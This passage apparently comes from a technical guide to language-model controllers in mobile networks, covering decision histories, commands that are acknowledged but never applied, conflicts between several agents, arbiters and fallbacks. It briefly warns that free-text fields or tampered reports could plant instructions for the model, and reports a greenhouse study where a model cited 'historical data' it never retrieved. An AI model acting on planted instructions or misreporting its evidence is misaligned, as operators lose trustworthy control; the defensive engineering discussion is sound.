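This method requires even more knowledge of the network, because the simulation has to include the dead time, the growth in traffic and the way the phones respond. The filter's guarantee is only as reliable as that simulation. The absolute limits are still useful as a backup because they don't depend on any prediction.

As with the failing power supply, the step limit can prevent a necessary change. If B is at 93% and its own traffic is about to grow by 10 points, the barrier formula requires a change of −1.9 dB. A step limit of 1.5 dB would reduce that change to −1.5 dB and leave B at 94% instead of the planned 91.5%. The designer can give the filter a larger step limit for changes that relieve an overload, or choose a smaller α so that those changes start earlier.

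## Showing the model its recent decisions and their results

In the dead-time example, a four-cycle cooldown stopped the offset from swinging between −1 and 5 dB, but it made the controller wait. Showing the model a record of its recent changes can stop the swing without that delay.

Suppose the controller adds its changes from the last three cycles, which the measurements don't show yet, to the offset in the old reading. It then compares the sum with the correct offset, 2 dB.

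| Cycle | Offset in the old reading | Pending changes | Sum | Change | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The offset reaches 2 dB after two cycles and stays there. With the cooldown it needed five.

The method depends on knowing how strongly a change acts, because real measurements are of load and the controller has to convert the pending decibels into points of load. If each decibel moves the load by 6 points but the controller assumes 3, it underestimates the effect still to come, and the offset swings between 0 and 4 dB indefinitely. This swing is only a third smaller than the swing without any record of past decisions.

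A language model can do the same sum if the history window contains the pending changes. The window also makes reversals visible. Changes of +1, −1, +1 and −1 dB may each look reasonable given the load at the time, but listed together they are clearly an oscillation. Finished entries also show the direction and size of a setting's effect, which a single snapshot can't. A1gent's tuner uses its log of past actions this way when it adjusts the step size.

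### What each entry should contain

Each entry needs the time, the measurements before the decision, the change the model proposed, the change the program applied, the measurements after a stated delay, and the name of any guardrail that fired. The window below shows five entries for cell B at 18:05. The offset started at 2 dB, the step limit is 1.5 dB, and a crowd added 24 points to cell A's load at 18:02. As in the dead-time example, a change first shows up in the measurements four cycles after the decision.

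| Time | Load before (A / B) | Proposed | Applied | Load four minutes later (A / B) | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 65% / 59% | +0.5 dB | +0.5 dB | 86% / 62% | none |
| 18:01 | 65% / 59% | 0 | 0 | 86% / 62% | none |
| 18:02 | 89% / 59% | +4 dB | +1.5 dB | due 18:06 | step limit |
| 18:03 | 89% / 59% | +0.5 dB | +0.5 dB | due 18:07 | none |
| 18:04 | 86% / 62% | 0 | 0 | due 18:08 | none |

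At 18:05 the loads are still 86% and 62%. Each decibel of offset moves 6 percentage points of load from A to B, so a model given only these loads would raise the offset by another 2 dB. The last three rows show that 2 dB of change has yet to take effect. That change will bring both cells to 74%, so the model should leave the offset as it is.

The record must include the applied change because the pending sum is wrong without it. If the window contained only proposals, the pending changes would appear to total 4.5 dB. The model would then predict that A would fall to 59% and B would rise to 89%, which would seem to justify lowering the offset by 2.5 dB. Chauhan and Pendyala avoid this error by including the executed actions in the next prompt. The proposal is still worth showing next to the applied change, because the difference between them shows that a limit, rather than the network, held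 the offset back.

The delay before the final measurement matters just as much. Chauhan and Pendyala's program takes a second reading half a second after each change, but the error rates in that reading are two-minute averages, so they can barely reflect the change. The design in *Agentic AI-RAN* instead keeps a ledger of changes whose effects are still pending, and counts a change as a success only if the predicted effect appears within a set period. If service gets worse after a delay, the ledger links the drop to the change that caused it rather than to the controller's latest action.

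The results must also be real measurements, because calculated results would only show the model the programmer's formula. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, describe an early prototype that calculated delay from only the current resource share and the offered load, so the figure was the same in every repeated run. They replaced the calculation with measurements from timestamped test packets.

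### Commands that the network never carries out

A program normally fills in the "applied" column when the network acknowledges the command, but an acknowledgement can be false. Many research testbeds, including several in this field, use the open-source 5G software OpenAirInterface. In *OpenTwin*, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) found that every control handler in the OpenAirInterface release they tested reports success without passing the command to the scheduler, the part of the base station that divides radio capacity among phones.

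Hashemi Natanzi and Tang found a similar fault in the OpenAirInterface function for slices, which are reserved shares of a cell's capacity. The function acknowledges commands without acting on them and fills its reports with random data. The usual protection against a lost command is to read the setting back, but that doesn't help when the report is random. They say of earlier work that "[s]tudies that exercise this path without verifying enforcement measure nothing." They had to write the missing enforcement code before they could start their own experiment.

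Unapplied commands are especially harmful to a controller that relies on its own record. Suppose the network in the dead-time example acknowledges every change but doesn't apply any of them. The controller raises the offset twice, counts 2 dB as pending and waits. When enough time passes with no effect on the reading, it raises the offset again. By cycle 10, the logged offset has reached the 6 dB maximum, but the actual offset is still 0 dB.

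Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite fault, in which the base station applied a command but the controller read the reply as a failure to acknowledge. This happened because two versions of the control protocol encode an acknowledgement differently. A program that relied on this reply would not log the change, so it would leave the change out of the pending sum and overshoot.

Only a measurement of the network itself can show whether a command took effect. Zhang and colleagues attached a second make of base-station software, srsRAN, and compared each command with what the scheduler did. The scheduler allocated exactly the commanded share every time; for example, a command for 50% of 51 resource blocks means 25 blocks. A handover offset has no such direct counter, but the program can check it by its effect on load. A change of 1.5 dB should move the load by about 9 points after four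 minutes. A change of 0.5 dB moves it by only 3, which ordinary variation in traffic can hide. An engineer should therefore test each type of command once with a large change, at a quiet hour, before the loop goes live. After that, the program can mark every entry as unconfirmed until the loads have moved as expected, and stop making changes when several large ones in a row stay unconfirmed.

### How far back the window should reach

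The window has to cover at least the dead time. If the window in the dead-time example holds only the last two changes, each change drops out one cycle too early and the controller makes part of it again. The offset then keeps wandering between 1 and 3 dB. The model also needs some entries with known results to learn from, so with a dead time of three cycles, six to eight rows is a reasonable start. The five rows in the table above are enough to calculate the pending sum, but they include only two results.

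Whether a longer window is better depends on what the model does with it. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, tested several lengths on a 5G testbed. A simple formula controls the share of radio capacity that a group of users receives:

> new share = old share + gain × (target throughput − measured throughput)

The language model adjusts only the gain. After every three to five new throughput targets, the program averages the number of corrections the formula needed to reach each one. If the average is above two, the program calls the model and shows it the last ten gains with their averages. The prompt includes a rule of thumb that the model should keep raising the gain if the average fell as the gain rose, and otherwise reverse direction. In one run, the gain started at 0.3 and the formula needed about five corrections. After the model raised the gain to 0.7, the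 formula needed only one or two. Then the radio signal got worse and the average rose to 3.5. The model raised the gain to 1.1 and then to 1.5, at which point one correction was enough.

With GPT-4o as the model, the comparison of window lengths came out as follows.

| Past entries shown | Attempts to find a good gain | Standard deviation | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.1 | 2.0 | about 0.47 s |
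| 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 | about 0.47 s |
| 100 | 2.0 | not given | 1.1 s |

Ten entries reduced the average number of attempts only slightly but halved the spread, so the main benefit was fewer long searches. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein chose ten as the best compromise, partly because 100 entries made the model exceed the 1 s limit of the near-real-time layer. Going from 10 to 100 entries saved more attempts than going from none to 10, although they write that more than ten add little accuracy. In a loop that runs once a minute, an extra 0.6 s doesn't matter, so on this evidence 100 entries would be the better choice.

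The effect was larger when GPT-4o set the capacity share itself, without the formula. Throughput missed its target by a root-mean-square average of 17.5 Mbit/s with no history and 8.8 Mbit/s with 150 past actions. The second figure is close to the 7.7 Mbit/s that the formula achieved with a well-chosen gain and no language model. This makes sense because a model that sets the share directly has to know how much throughput a given share produces, and it can learn this only from past actions.

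A window of recent decisions and results helps only if the model can interpret it. In the gain-tuning design, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 reduced the formula's corrections to an average of 1.5. The 1-billion version left them at 59.5, about the same as the 61 made by a badly tuned formula that nobody adjusts.

Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, varied the length of the history in a different task, including between one and four of the latest measurements in each request. They simulated a computer sending data over a 10 Mbit/s link, with GPT-4o-mini setting the congestion window, which is the amount of data that may be in transit before the sender has to wait for confirmation. The program called the model when the delay passed a threshold, then waited at least two seconds before the next call so that the change could take effect.

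| Measurements shown | Mean round-trip delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.6 ms | 5.8 ms |
| 2 | 96.0 ms | 4.5 ms |
| 3 | 95.3 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 4 | 92.8 ms | 3.5 ms |

Throughput stayed at 9.99 Mbit/s. Nearly all of the reduction in delay came from adding the second measurement, probably because it takes two readings to show whether delay is rising or falling. The third made the results steadier. Qin and colleagues didn't test more than four measurements, so their experiment doesn't show where the benefit ends.

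The same study shows that a history can be one-sided. The prompt allowed the model to raise, lower or keep the congestion window, but in all four network conditions it almost always lowered or kept it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the program calling the model only when the delay was high, so that nearly every measurement it received indicated congestion. In a later version, the program called the model after a fixed number of confirmed packets and also after mild packet loss. On the most variable link, the delay then fell by a further 12 to 15% with no loss of throughput. They also rewrote the prompt for that version, so the new trigger may not explain the whole improvement. But a program that fills its history window at regular intervals, including periods without congestion, avoids a one-sided history with almost no overhead.

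*Agentic AI-RAN* also compares a controller with and without memory, in a simulation of 12 cells. The version without memory lost its long-term store of past episodes and proven combinations of settings, but kept its short windows of recent KPIs. The delay of the slowest packets rose because the controller had to find good combinations again each time. This supports keeping a library of what worked before, but doesn't show whether the last few decisions matter. The size of the effect is also hard to judge, since the published chart rescales every measure so that the best version scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

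### When old entries stop being true

Each decibel of offset moves 6 points of load at noon but only 1 at night. If the window still contains noon's results in the evening, the model will greatly overestimate the effect of each change. The Symbiotic Agents run has the same problem over a shorter period. A gain of 0.7 worked well until the signal got worse and then worked badly, so the memory held two entries for 0.7 with opposite results. Each entry recorded only a gain and an average, not the signal, so the model had no information to explain the difference.

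Shortening the window limits this problem but also removes useful evidence. It is better to log the conditions with each entry, such as the number of active phones, and drop finished entries from the prompt when conditions have changed a lot. Pending changes have to stay in the window even then, because they will still take effect.

### The case for sending no history

Wadayama deliberately leaves history out of the power-allocation requests. This keeps them short and cheap, and it prevents an error in one call from carrying over to the next through the prompt. It also makes decisions easier to check, because an engineer who wants to know why the model chose certain weights has to look at only one state and one policy.

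These are good reasons for that system. The optimiser is so much faster than the model that the effect of one call is mostly visible by the next. The summary also lists the current weights, so it includes the outcome of the model's last decision, though not when the decision was made. In the two-cell loop, a change takes four minutes to show, and a snapshot of the loads leaves out the most important fact, which is that a recent change may not have shown its effect yet.

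A designer can combine the two approaches by having ordinary code read the record and add its conclusion to the snapshot. For 18:05, the request would contain one extra line: "Offset 4.5 dB. Changes of +2 dB not yet visible. Expected loads when they are: A 74%, B 74%." The model then doesn't have to find three rows in a table and add them up, which language models sometimes get wrong. The request stays short, and the full record remains in the log for engineers. This is probably the best way to handle pending changes, but the expected loads depend on the figure of 6 points per decibel, so the code should keep updating that figure from finished entries.

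### How a history misleads the model

**A coincidence can look like an effect.** In the 18:00 row of the table, the program raised B's offset by 0.5 dB, and four minutes later A's load was 21 points higher. The crowd caused the increase, and without the change A would have been at 89% instead of 86%. But a model that follows the rule "continue if it improved, otherwise reverse" would lower the offset and send more phones to the crowded cell. Logging a quantity that the setting can't affect helps separate the setting's effect from outside changes. At least in this example, moving phones between the cells doesn't change the sum of their loads, so the rise in that sum from 124 to 148 points must be new traffic.

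**The model may copy its own past choices.** Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts. Qin and colleagues took a random decision from a run of a standard algorithm and added it to the instructions as an example. The model then gave values close to those in the example, whatever the current measurements were, and the mean delay rose from 92.8 to 113.2 ms. Entries in a history window can also act as examples, so four increases in a row may lead the model to make a fifth.

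Experiments outside networks show that copying can also be useful. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) had GPT-4o regulate the temperature of a small greenhouse, a box about half a metre wide with a 100 W heater and a fan. When GPT-4o could search a database of earlier runs, it tended to repeat heater and fan settings that had worked in similar situations, and the heater was mostly either fully on or fully off. Even so, this version had one of the lowest average temperature errors of those tested. In the published examples, the earlier runs came from a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the greenhouse, so GPT-4o had good decisions to copy. A language model that controls a network and sees only its own past decisions may not.

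In one case, the query for past measurements never ran. The greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and had to reach 31 °C. The model set the heater to 75%, close to what it had chosen shortly before, and switched on the fan, which cools the greenhouse. Its explanation cited "historical data" that hadn't been retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues suggest a simple check in code that blocks any action unless the query has returned at least one row. The same check suits a network control loop whose record is missing or out of date.

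**A short history can miss slow drift.** If the model raises the offset by 0.1 dB every ten minutes, a five-minute window shows at most one step and often none. After six hours the offset has moved 3.6 dB. A line listing the offset an hour ago, the offset a day ago and the operator's normal value makes the drift visible without a longer table.

**A decision history prolongs the effect of false measurements.** Without a history, a corrupt reading affects one decision, but in a five-row window it can affect five or more, because it may appear both as the result of one change and as the starting point of another. A sensor that always returns the same value makes every change appear to have no effect, and a model may respond by proposing larger changes. Someone who can tamper with the reports could do worse by making harmful changes look successful, until the model draws the wrong conclusion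 from its record. Free text is also a risk, because a cell name or an alarm message could contain instructions to the model. The program should admit only numbers and fixed codes to the window, check them against plausible ranges, and delete entries found to be false.

### Letting code act on the record

A history window can guide the model but does not restrict its actions. In Chauhan and Pendyala's tests, each prompt contained the recent actions and an instruction to restore a server gradually, only after several intervals without errors. Even so, in 80.4% of the runs the model repeatedly removed at least one server and put it back. In 149 runs the model removed exactly the faulty servers at some point, but in 83 of those it had undone that decision by the end.

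The record becomes a guardrail only when ordinary code uses it to refuse or change a proposal. A cooldown is the simplest case because it needs only the time of the last change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang show that a cooldown longer than the loop's total delay prevents overshoot from old readings. *Agentic AI-RAN* uses a narrower rule that forbids the controller from reversing a recent change for a set time unless a safety check requires it. This stops rapid reversals but still allows further steps in the same direction, so it doesn't prevent overshoot by itself.

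Code can also limit the total change whose effects haven't yet appeared in the measurements, just as the congestion window limits how much unconfirmed data may be in transit. Suppose the new change and those of the previous three cycles may add up to at most 2 dB. With a step limit of 1.5 dB, the 5 dB move for the football crowd then takes nine cycles. With a four-cycle cooldown instead of the limit on the total, it takes thirteen. With only the step limit it takes four, but the program completes the move before the first measurement shows whether it was a good idea.

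## When several controllers act on the same network

The calculations for cells A and B assume that only one program moves load between them. Suppose B also borders cells C and D, and three agents each balance one pair: A and B, C and B, and D and B. Each agent's step limit is 5 points of load per cycle. B is at 70% load and its three neighbours are at 85%, so each agent sensibly moves 5 points to B, which receives 15 points in one cycle.

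Dead time, the delay before a change shows in the measurements, makes this worse. If it lasts four cycles, each agent can make four moves before it has any evidence that B is filling up. One agent would bring B to 90% of its capacity, the edge of the safe operating envelope, while three would bring it to 130%. No guardrail fires, because every move is within the step limit of the agent that made it. The most that can be added to B per cycle is the sum of the three limits, and no agent's program checks that sum.

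An experiment from outside networking gives some reason to doubt that the agents' mistakes will partly cancel out. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 language-model agents on a simulated circle. Each agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay, and no prompt asked them to synchronise. When GPT-5.4-mini received the positions as six summary numbers, the agents bunched together in all 12 runs in which they moved in the direction they chose. When it received a histogram, they never did. With a Claude model and the larger of two step sizes, the results were reversed. The agents had no task, so this is only indirect evidence about load balancing. But it suggests that the format of a prompt can determine whether several agents move at once, and an engineer would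 have to run the agents together to find out whether they do.

### Agents with opposed goals

Suppose a cell can use either 25 resource blocks, which give 20 Mbit/s, or 50, which give 40 Mbit/s. A throughput agent adds blocks when the rate is below 35 Mbit/s, and an energy-saving agent removes them when the rate is above 25 Mbit/s. The throughput agent switches the cell from 25 blocks to 50, the energy-saving agent switches it back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each change is within both the step limit and the absolute limits.

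Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, give a test for whether two such agents can share a setting. Each agent has a target for the KPI and a tolerance, which is the size of its deadband on either side of the target. A value that satisfies both agents exists only if:

> gap between the targets ≤ first tolerance + second tolerance

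The two agents above have targets of 45 and 15 Mbit/s. If each has a tolerance of 10 Mbit/s, they fail the test, because the gap of 30 between their targets is more than their combined tolerance of 20. With targets of 35 and 25 they would pass, because any rate from 25 to 35 Mbit/s satisfies both. But they would still reverse each other's changes, because the cell can only deliver 20 or 40 Mbit/s, and both are outside that range.

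Zolghadr and colleagues found the same limitation when they simulated one cell with similarly coarse steps. They measured the average percentage by which throughput fell outside the agents' acceptable ranges. With tolerances of 10 Mbit/s, agents that shared control kept this average below 0.2% when their targets were up to 17 Mbit/s apart. It rose to about 5.8% for gaps of 18 to 20 Mbit/s, because no available number of blocks gave a rate in the narrow overlap between the ranges. In another test, 30 users or fewer generated too little traffic to reach the shared range, whatever the agents did.

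### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, divides conflicts into three types. The examples below come from *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers.

| Type | Example | When code can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: same setting | One agent lowers a handover offset to relieve a crowded cell, while another raises it to prevent early handovers | Before the change, because both commands name the same setting |
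| Indirect: different settings, same KPI | One agent changes an antenna's tilt and another changes the offset, and both move the border between the cells | Before the change, if engineers have listed which settings affect which KPIs |
| Implicit: no visible link | One agent switches off a carrier (a band of spectrum) to save energy, and throughput falls for users that another agent is responsible for | Usually only after the KPI gets worse |

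In a direct conflict, the later command overwrites the earlier one without notice. The agent that sent the earlier command measures no effect and tries again in the next cycle, as it would if the network had never applied the command.

An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one when engineers discover the link and add it to their list. The link is hard to find because traffic, weather or a third agent could have caused the same drop in throughput. No study that Wadud and colleagues reviewed detected an implicit conflict, identified its cause, corrected it and confirmed the recovery on a physical testbed.

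### One writer, fixed priority and shared budgets

The simplest remedy is to let only one program write each setting. This ends direct conflicts, but one program can still set the tilt while another sets the offset.

When two commands clash, a fixed priority order, which A1gent also uses, determines which one takes effect. This can worsen performance when the agents could have shared the setting. In one test of compatible agents by Zolghadr and colleagues, shared control left throughput about 0.2% outside the acceptable ranges, compared with about 4% when the energy agent had priority. They therefore use priority only for agents that fail the compatibility test.

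A shared change budget for the cell that receives the load solves the problem of the three agents around cell B. B is at 70% and can take 20 more points. Because changes take four cycles to show, it can accept 5 points per cycle from all its neighbours together. If only A needs relief, A's agent can use all 5, whereas separate limits would hold it to 1.67.

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines all three remedies. Four agents submit targets, such as a data rate or an energy cap, and a single optimiser chooses the power and spectrum for every user. The optimiser must stay within physical limits, guarantee a minimum rate for protected users, and keep to budgets for the whole network. For example, in one update at most one cell may switch on or off and at most three users may change cell. Within these limits, it meets the agents' targets in order of priority.

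Xia and colleagues compared xTRUCE with a method that turns each agent's most demanding target into a command and clamps the results to the physical limits. In a simulation of four cells, the clamped commands never broke a physical limit, but they left at least one protected user below the guaranteed 2 Mbit/s in 65 to 92% of cycles, depending on how badly the team had corrupted the agents' targets. xTRUCE never broke the guarantee, though the team had excluded cases where it was physically impossible to meet. The optimiser also relies on a formula for each user's data rate, so it shares the weakness of the safety filters that predict a cell's load. Still, the comparison is good evidence that clamping to physical limits doesn't protect a service.

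Strict priority also makes the top agent's mistakes more harmful, so targets need absolute limits too. xTRUCE checks the format and scope of each target but not its size. If the top agent mistakenly set a target of 1,000 Mbit/s, the optimiser would try to meet it before any other, and users without a guaranteed rate could lose most of their capacity.

### An arbiter with a stability condition

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang built AURA, an arbiter for two agents that share one cell with 51 resource blocks. The cell has two slices. Slice 1 needs a delay of at most 18 ms, and slice 2 needs at least 8 Mbit/s. A service agent adjusts each slice's quota, which is the most blocks that slice may use. An energy agent adjusts a cap on the total, lowering it when less than 72% of the cap is in use and raising it when more than 92% is. Both agents follow fixed rules instead of using a language model and act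 every 5 s in steps of 2 blocks.

The service agent reduces delay by giving slice 1 spare capacity. The energy agent treats that capacity as waste and lowers the cap. If the cap falls below the sum of the quotas, the base station shrinks both quotas in proportion. The delay then rises, and the service agent raises slice 1's quota again.

With AURA, the agents send proposals to the arbiter, which applies a proposal only if it passes three checks:

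- After the change, the quotas add up to no more than the cap, the cap is no more than 51 blocks, and slice 1 keeps a minimum quota.
- Neither agent has changed the same setting in the last 8 s.
- The change is at least 1 block.

If proposals clash, restoring a missed service target comes first, then throughput, then energy saving. The arbiter returns each rejected proposal with the reason.

The paper supports this design with two propositions, each with a sketch of a proof. The first covers the agents without the arbiter. Let *g* be the combined strength of their reactions: how much the quota changes per block of cap, multiplied by how much the cap changes per block of quota. If *g* is above 1 and the agents act on old measurements, the settings never settle, and they swing by at least:

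> step × (loop delay / time between actions, rounded up)

With a step of 2 blocks, an estimated loop delay of 7 s and an action every 5 s, the minimum swing is 4 blocks.

The second proposition, which concerns the arbiter, is that if the cooldown is longer than the loop delay and the minimum change is no larger than the agents' steps, the agents make a finite number of changes and then stop in a state that passes the checks. The cooldown ensures that each change to a setting is based on measurements that already reflect the previous change to it. Each accepted change then improves the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one. Since the settings have a finite number of values, the improvements must end.

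This argument assumes that the agents propose helpful changes, but the arbiter doesn't check whether they help. A language model that switched slice 1's quota between 22 and 24 blocks once every 10 s would pass all three checks and could continue indefinitely. The limits on the quotas and the cap hold for any agent, but the system may never settle.

The cooldown applies to each setting separately, so an agent may change a quota based on a delay reading that doesn't yet reflect a new cap. For settings that affect the same KPI, such as tilt and offset, one shared cooldown would be safer.

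Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tested AURA on real 5G software with a simulated radio link and two simulated phones. Each run lasted six minutes and included two surges in slice 1's traffic. The table gives averages over five runs. Its figures for how much the settings moved exclude the first 40 s.

| Measure | No agents | Service agent only | Both agents | Both agents with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
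| Movement of the cap | 0 | 0 | 8.4 blocks | 0.4 blocks |
| Movement of slice 1's quota | 0 | 19.0 blocks | 10.4 blocks | 1.4 blocks |
| Slice 1 above 18 ms | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Slice 2 below 8 Mbit/s | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

AURA protected slice 2 and kept the cap almost still. The results are weaker evidence for the paper's main claim, that conflict between the agents caused the trouble. The service agent starved slice 2 more often alone than together with the energy agent. The cap had to stay still in the service agent's solo runs because that agent can't change it. Running the energy agent alone would settle the matter, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang didn't do that, and they didn't measure *g*. In the second half of the five runs without the arbiter, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks, so only one run reached the predicted minimum of 4.

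AURA stabilized the system mainly through its first check, which accounted for 537 of the 548 logged rejections. The cooldown accounted for the other 11. The first check mostly rejected attempts by the energy agent to lower the cap below the sum of the quotas. The settings ended up at about 26 blocks for slice 1, 18 for slice 2 and a cap of 44. In that state, the service agent can't raise a quota and the energy agent can't lower the cap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a larger cap as a single change.

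Slice 1 did worst with AURA, but its delay exceeded 18 ms more than 80% of the time in every arrangement because the simulated radio was slow. The paper doesn't fully explain the difference. Fixed settings with no agents did about as well for slice 2 and better for slice 1, so in this test AURA kept the two agents from doing harm but didn't make them useful.

### Predicting conflicts with a language model

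AURA doesn't predict how a change will affect the KPIs. Kwon and Zhang, in *Open RAN Conflict Agents*, describe a system called ORCA that does. It first uses network logs to calculate how strongly each setting affects each KPI. These effects depend on conditions, since a cut in power hardly matters in a quiet cell but reduces throughput in a full one. Collecting enough new logs can take days, so when conditions change a lot, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) estimates the new effects in four steps:

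1. It writes the KPI as a formula, such as throughput = the smaller of capacity and demand.
2. It replaces the terms with measurable quantities, such as signal quality and the number of resource blocks.
3. It simplifies the formula where an exact solution is impractical.
4. It calculates how much larger or smaller each setting's effect is than under the known conditions.

At each step, the model can search technical standards and reference material. The whole process takes about 33 s. Ordinary code then checks each agent's request in under 1 ms:

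> predicted change in KPI = (usual effect of the setting / usual variation of the setting) × requested change

Suppose power usually varies by 2 dB, which changes throughput by 20 Mbit/s. The formula then predicts that a request to cut power by 3 dB will reduce throughput by 30 Mbit/s. If the operator's threshold is 15 Mbit/s, the code reports a conflict and follows the operator's policy on whether to reject the request. The formula is linear, which is a poor fit for handovers.

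Kwon and Zhang tested the estimates in a simulation with two base stations and 32 unfamiliar sets of conditions. They measured error in two ways, and a perfect estimate would score zero on both.

| Method | Error in relative effects | Error in size of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from known conditions | 0.061 | 0.589 |
| Language model without the four steps | 0.103 | 0.300 |
| ORCA | 0.024 | 0.105 |

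These figures measure how well ORCA estimates the effects of settings. The paper doesn't report what share of conflicts ORCA catches or how often it raises a false alarm. It gives only example cases. In one, a throughput agent asked for more power and more resource blocks. ORCA allowed the extra power but refused the extra blocks, because they would have come from delay-sensitive traffic.

Wadud and colleagues note that ORCA judges each request separately and doesn't analyse how requests interact. The three agents around cell B could therefore each get approval to move 5 points, even if B can't take the combined 15. To prevent this, the code would have to add up the predicted effects of all requests, including approved changes that haven't shown up in the measurements yet.

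### What the history window must contain

A model whose history includes only its own changes will attribute other agents' results to those changes. Suppose it raises B's offset by 1 dB while another agent tilts A's antenna, and each change takes 6 points of load off A. The model's history window shows a change of 1 dB and a drop of 12 points. The next time it needs to move 12 points, it raises the offset by 1 dB and moves only 6. The model can also attribute a harmful effect of another agent's change to its own, for example if an energy agent switches off part of A's capacity just after the model has raised the offset.

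The window therefore needs to include every change other agents made to settings that affect the same KPI, with the time and applied size of each. Pending changes matter most. In the example with three agents, an agent that counts only its own four moves predicts that B will reach 90%, although 60 points of change are pending.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that agents from different vendors have no standard way to learn about each other. But the program that writes the settings has the full list of changes and can add it to each agent's prompt. It should also include rejected changes and the reasons for rejection. Xia and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model started with an impossible target and had 16 rounds to revise it.

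| Feedback to the model | Rounds with target unmet, ChatGPT-5.6 | Rounds with target unmet, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| Whether the target was met | 79% | 82% |
| Size of the shortfall and the limits responsible | 24% | 29% |

The models improved by asking for something achievable, so the table measures how realistic their requests became, not how well the network performed.

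Even a complete list can't separate the effects of two changes that always happen together. If the offset and the tilt change by the same amounts in every cycle, a drop of 12 points could be 6 from each, or 10 from one and 2 from the other. A cycle in which only the offset changes would help separate the effects, and an arbiter can arrange one by making the agents take turns. When that isn't possible, the window should list the result as shared. Wadud and colleagues describe a method by Riggio that ranks the likely causes of a KPI change and reports shared responsibility when the data can't separate them.

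## What happens when the model fails or a change goes wrong

The step limit and the absolute limits apply to a number the model proposes. They don't help when a cycle produces no usable number, and they don't undo a permitted change that proves harmful. The program needs a fallback for these cases. It can hold the last value, return to a known good value, or hand the setting over to a conventional controller.

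### When no answer arrives in time

Holding the last value is the right response to a single missed cycle, because traffic rarely changes much in a minute and the next request will contain fresh measurements. The old value becomes less suitable for the network as the outage continues.

Suppose engineers work on cell A overnight, and the model raises cell B's offset to 6 dB so that B takes over most of A's phones. The work finishes at 05:00, but the model stops responding. Traffic then rises steadily from its night-time level, reaching its noon level by 09:00.

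| Time | B's load, offset held at 6 dB | B's load, offset returned to 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | 16% | 10% |
| 06:00 | 39% | 25% |
| 07:00 | 61% | 40% |
| 08:00 | 84% | 55% |
| 09:00 | 106% | 70% |

With the offset held, B's load passes the 90% limit at about 08:17. No guardrail fires, because the setting hasn't moved since the night.

Returning the offset to 0 dB would have prevented this, but at other times it would cause an overload. In the evening with the football crowd, an offset of 4.5 dB brought both cells to 74%. If the model failed then and the program returned the offset to 0 dB, 27 points of load would move back to A and bring it to 101%.

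A conventional controller can handle both situations because it reads the current loads. A simple one might check every four minutes and, if the loads differ by more than 15 points, shift the offset by 1 dB in favour of the less loaded cell. It would lower the offset during the morning rise and leave it alone while the crowd is there. However, engineers have to build and test this second controller, it can't follow a goal that an operator states in plain language, and it also needs measurements. If the measurements are missing too, the best remaining choice is a scheduled value known to be good for that time of day.

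A reasonable order is therefore to hold for a few minutes, then hand over to the conventional controller, and use the schedule if the measurements fail. The longest safe time to hold is roughly:

> holding time = margin / fastest growth in load − time to return − dead time

If B has 30 points of margin and its load can grow by 2 points a minute, the margin could run out in 15 minutes. Returning from 6 to 0 dB at 1.5 dB per minute takes four minutes, and the phones need another three minutes to respond. The program should therefore stop holding the 6 dB setting after eight minutes, which leaves seven for the return and the response.

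Some outages last much longer than that. In Fierce Network's interview *NGMN*, two project leads at NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, point out that a company can tell an engineer who has used up the month's AI credits to stop, but telling an agent in charge of a live service to stop could disrupt the service. A fallback for that case may have to run for days.

Smith and Pai (2026) propose a stricter rule in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*. Under this rule, software that can't reach the language model must keep monitoring and raising alarms but may not change anything. Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. It has no formal standing there and is due to expire on 25 September 2026. The draft is about repairing faults on routers and switches, where doing nothing leaves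 the device as it was. In a loop that adjusts a setting all day, the same rule means holding the last value indefinitely, which overloads B in the morning.

A reply that arrives three minutes late is based on outdated network conditions, so the program should number its requests and discard any reply that doesn't belong to the current cycle. The program can also crash, leaving nothing to run the fallback. In that case, a separate watchdog can take over, or the base station can let each change expire, as A1gent can.

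### When the answer is invalid

Unlike a missing reply, an unreadable one means the model is still running, so a second request may succeed. If time remains in the cycle, the program can repeat the request once and include the error message. Otherwise it holds the last value.

Smith and Pai treat every unparseable reply as a recommendation to call a human, because it means either that the AI has malfunctioned or that the situation is too complex. In a fast loop, that would produce too many alerts. At GLM-5.3-Flash's 8% failure rate on contradictory data, a loop that runs once a minute would alert an engineer about 115 times a day. If the program waited for three invalid replies in a row before alerting anyone, and the failures were independent, it would average less than one alert a day. In practice, failures would often come in groups because the same bad data causes several, and an engineer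 should look at those groups.

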